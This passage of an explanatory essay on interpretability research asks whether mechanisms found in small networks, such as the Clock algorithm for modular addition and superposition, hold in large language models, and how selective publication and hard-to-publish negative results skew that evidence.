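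The addition-table and trigonometric descriptions may be compatible. A number's last digit is its position on a circle with period 10, and the rough estimate resembles the straight part of the helix. But Kantamneni and Tegmark studied how models represent numbers, whereas Lindsey and colleagues studied which features affect which others, and the two groups used different models. Haiku may look up last digits without adding any angles.

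*Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, Anthropic's summary of its work on the tracing method, warns that some of what researchers see may come from their tools and not from the model. The researchers also needed a few hours to understand the circuits they found, even for prompts of only tens of words.

The modular-addition network alone could not have made anyone confident about how language models add, since small networks trained on the same sums can learn different algorithms. It was still very useful, because knowing about the Clock algorithm gave researchers a precise description to test and a reason to look for circles, which are not an obvious place to look for arithmetic.

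### Can the published successes be trusted as a sample?

Superposition, induction heads and trigonometric addition are famous partly because researchers found something like them in larger models. They are not a random sample of findings from small networks, so they are weak evidence of how often such findings hold in larger ones.

Selective publication can make findings from small networks seem much more likely to hold in large ones than they are. Suppose researchers check 40 findings in large models and 10 of them hold. If they publish 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, readers will see nine successes and six failures and conclude that 60% of findings hold, when 25% do.

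Failures are also harder to establish than successes. A researcher who doesn't find a mechanism in a large model may have looked in the wrong layer or used a poor tool, so a paper reporting its absence would be hard to write and easy to criticise. Clear reports that a toy network's mechanism is missing from large models are therefore rare, which can delay corrections. The circuit with the car and dog neurons stood for about six years as a leading example of superposition, and anyone who had looked for a second one without success would have had little to publish. The correction came from one of the circuit's discoverers.

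Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to the news summary of the debate about Cammarata's essay. If he is roughly right, the findings confirmed in large models come from a tiny part of those models, probably the part that most resembles what researchers already understood from small networks.

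Selective publication casts more doubt on some of these successes than on others. Loose matches, such as "large models also have overlapping features", are easy to accumulate because researchers can keep looking until they find one. A numerical prediction like Liu and colleagues' exponent is harder to match by luck, though they could have tried other predictions first. Results that cover several model families and sizes, such as inneratom-ai's, leave less room for choosing a favourable model.

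Researchers can reduce the problem by announcing a test before they know the result, as medical researchers do when they register a trial. In an informal example from the dispute about single neurons, inneratom-ai announced a labelling study of Cammarata's 90% figure before publishing any results, and promised to post what it finds.
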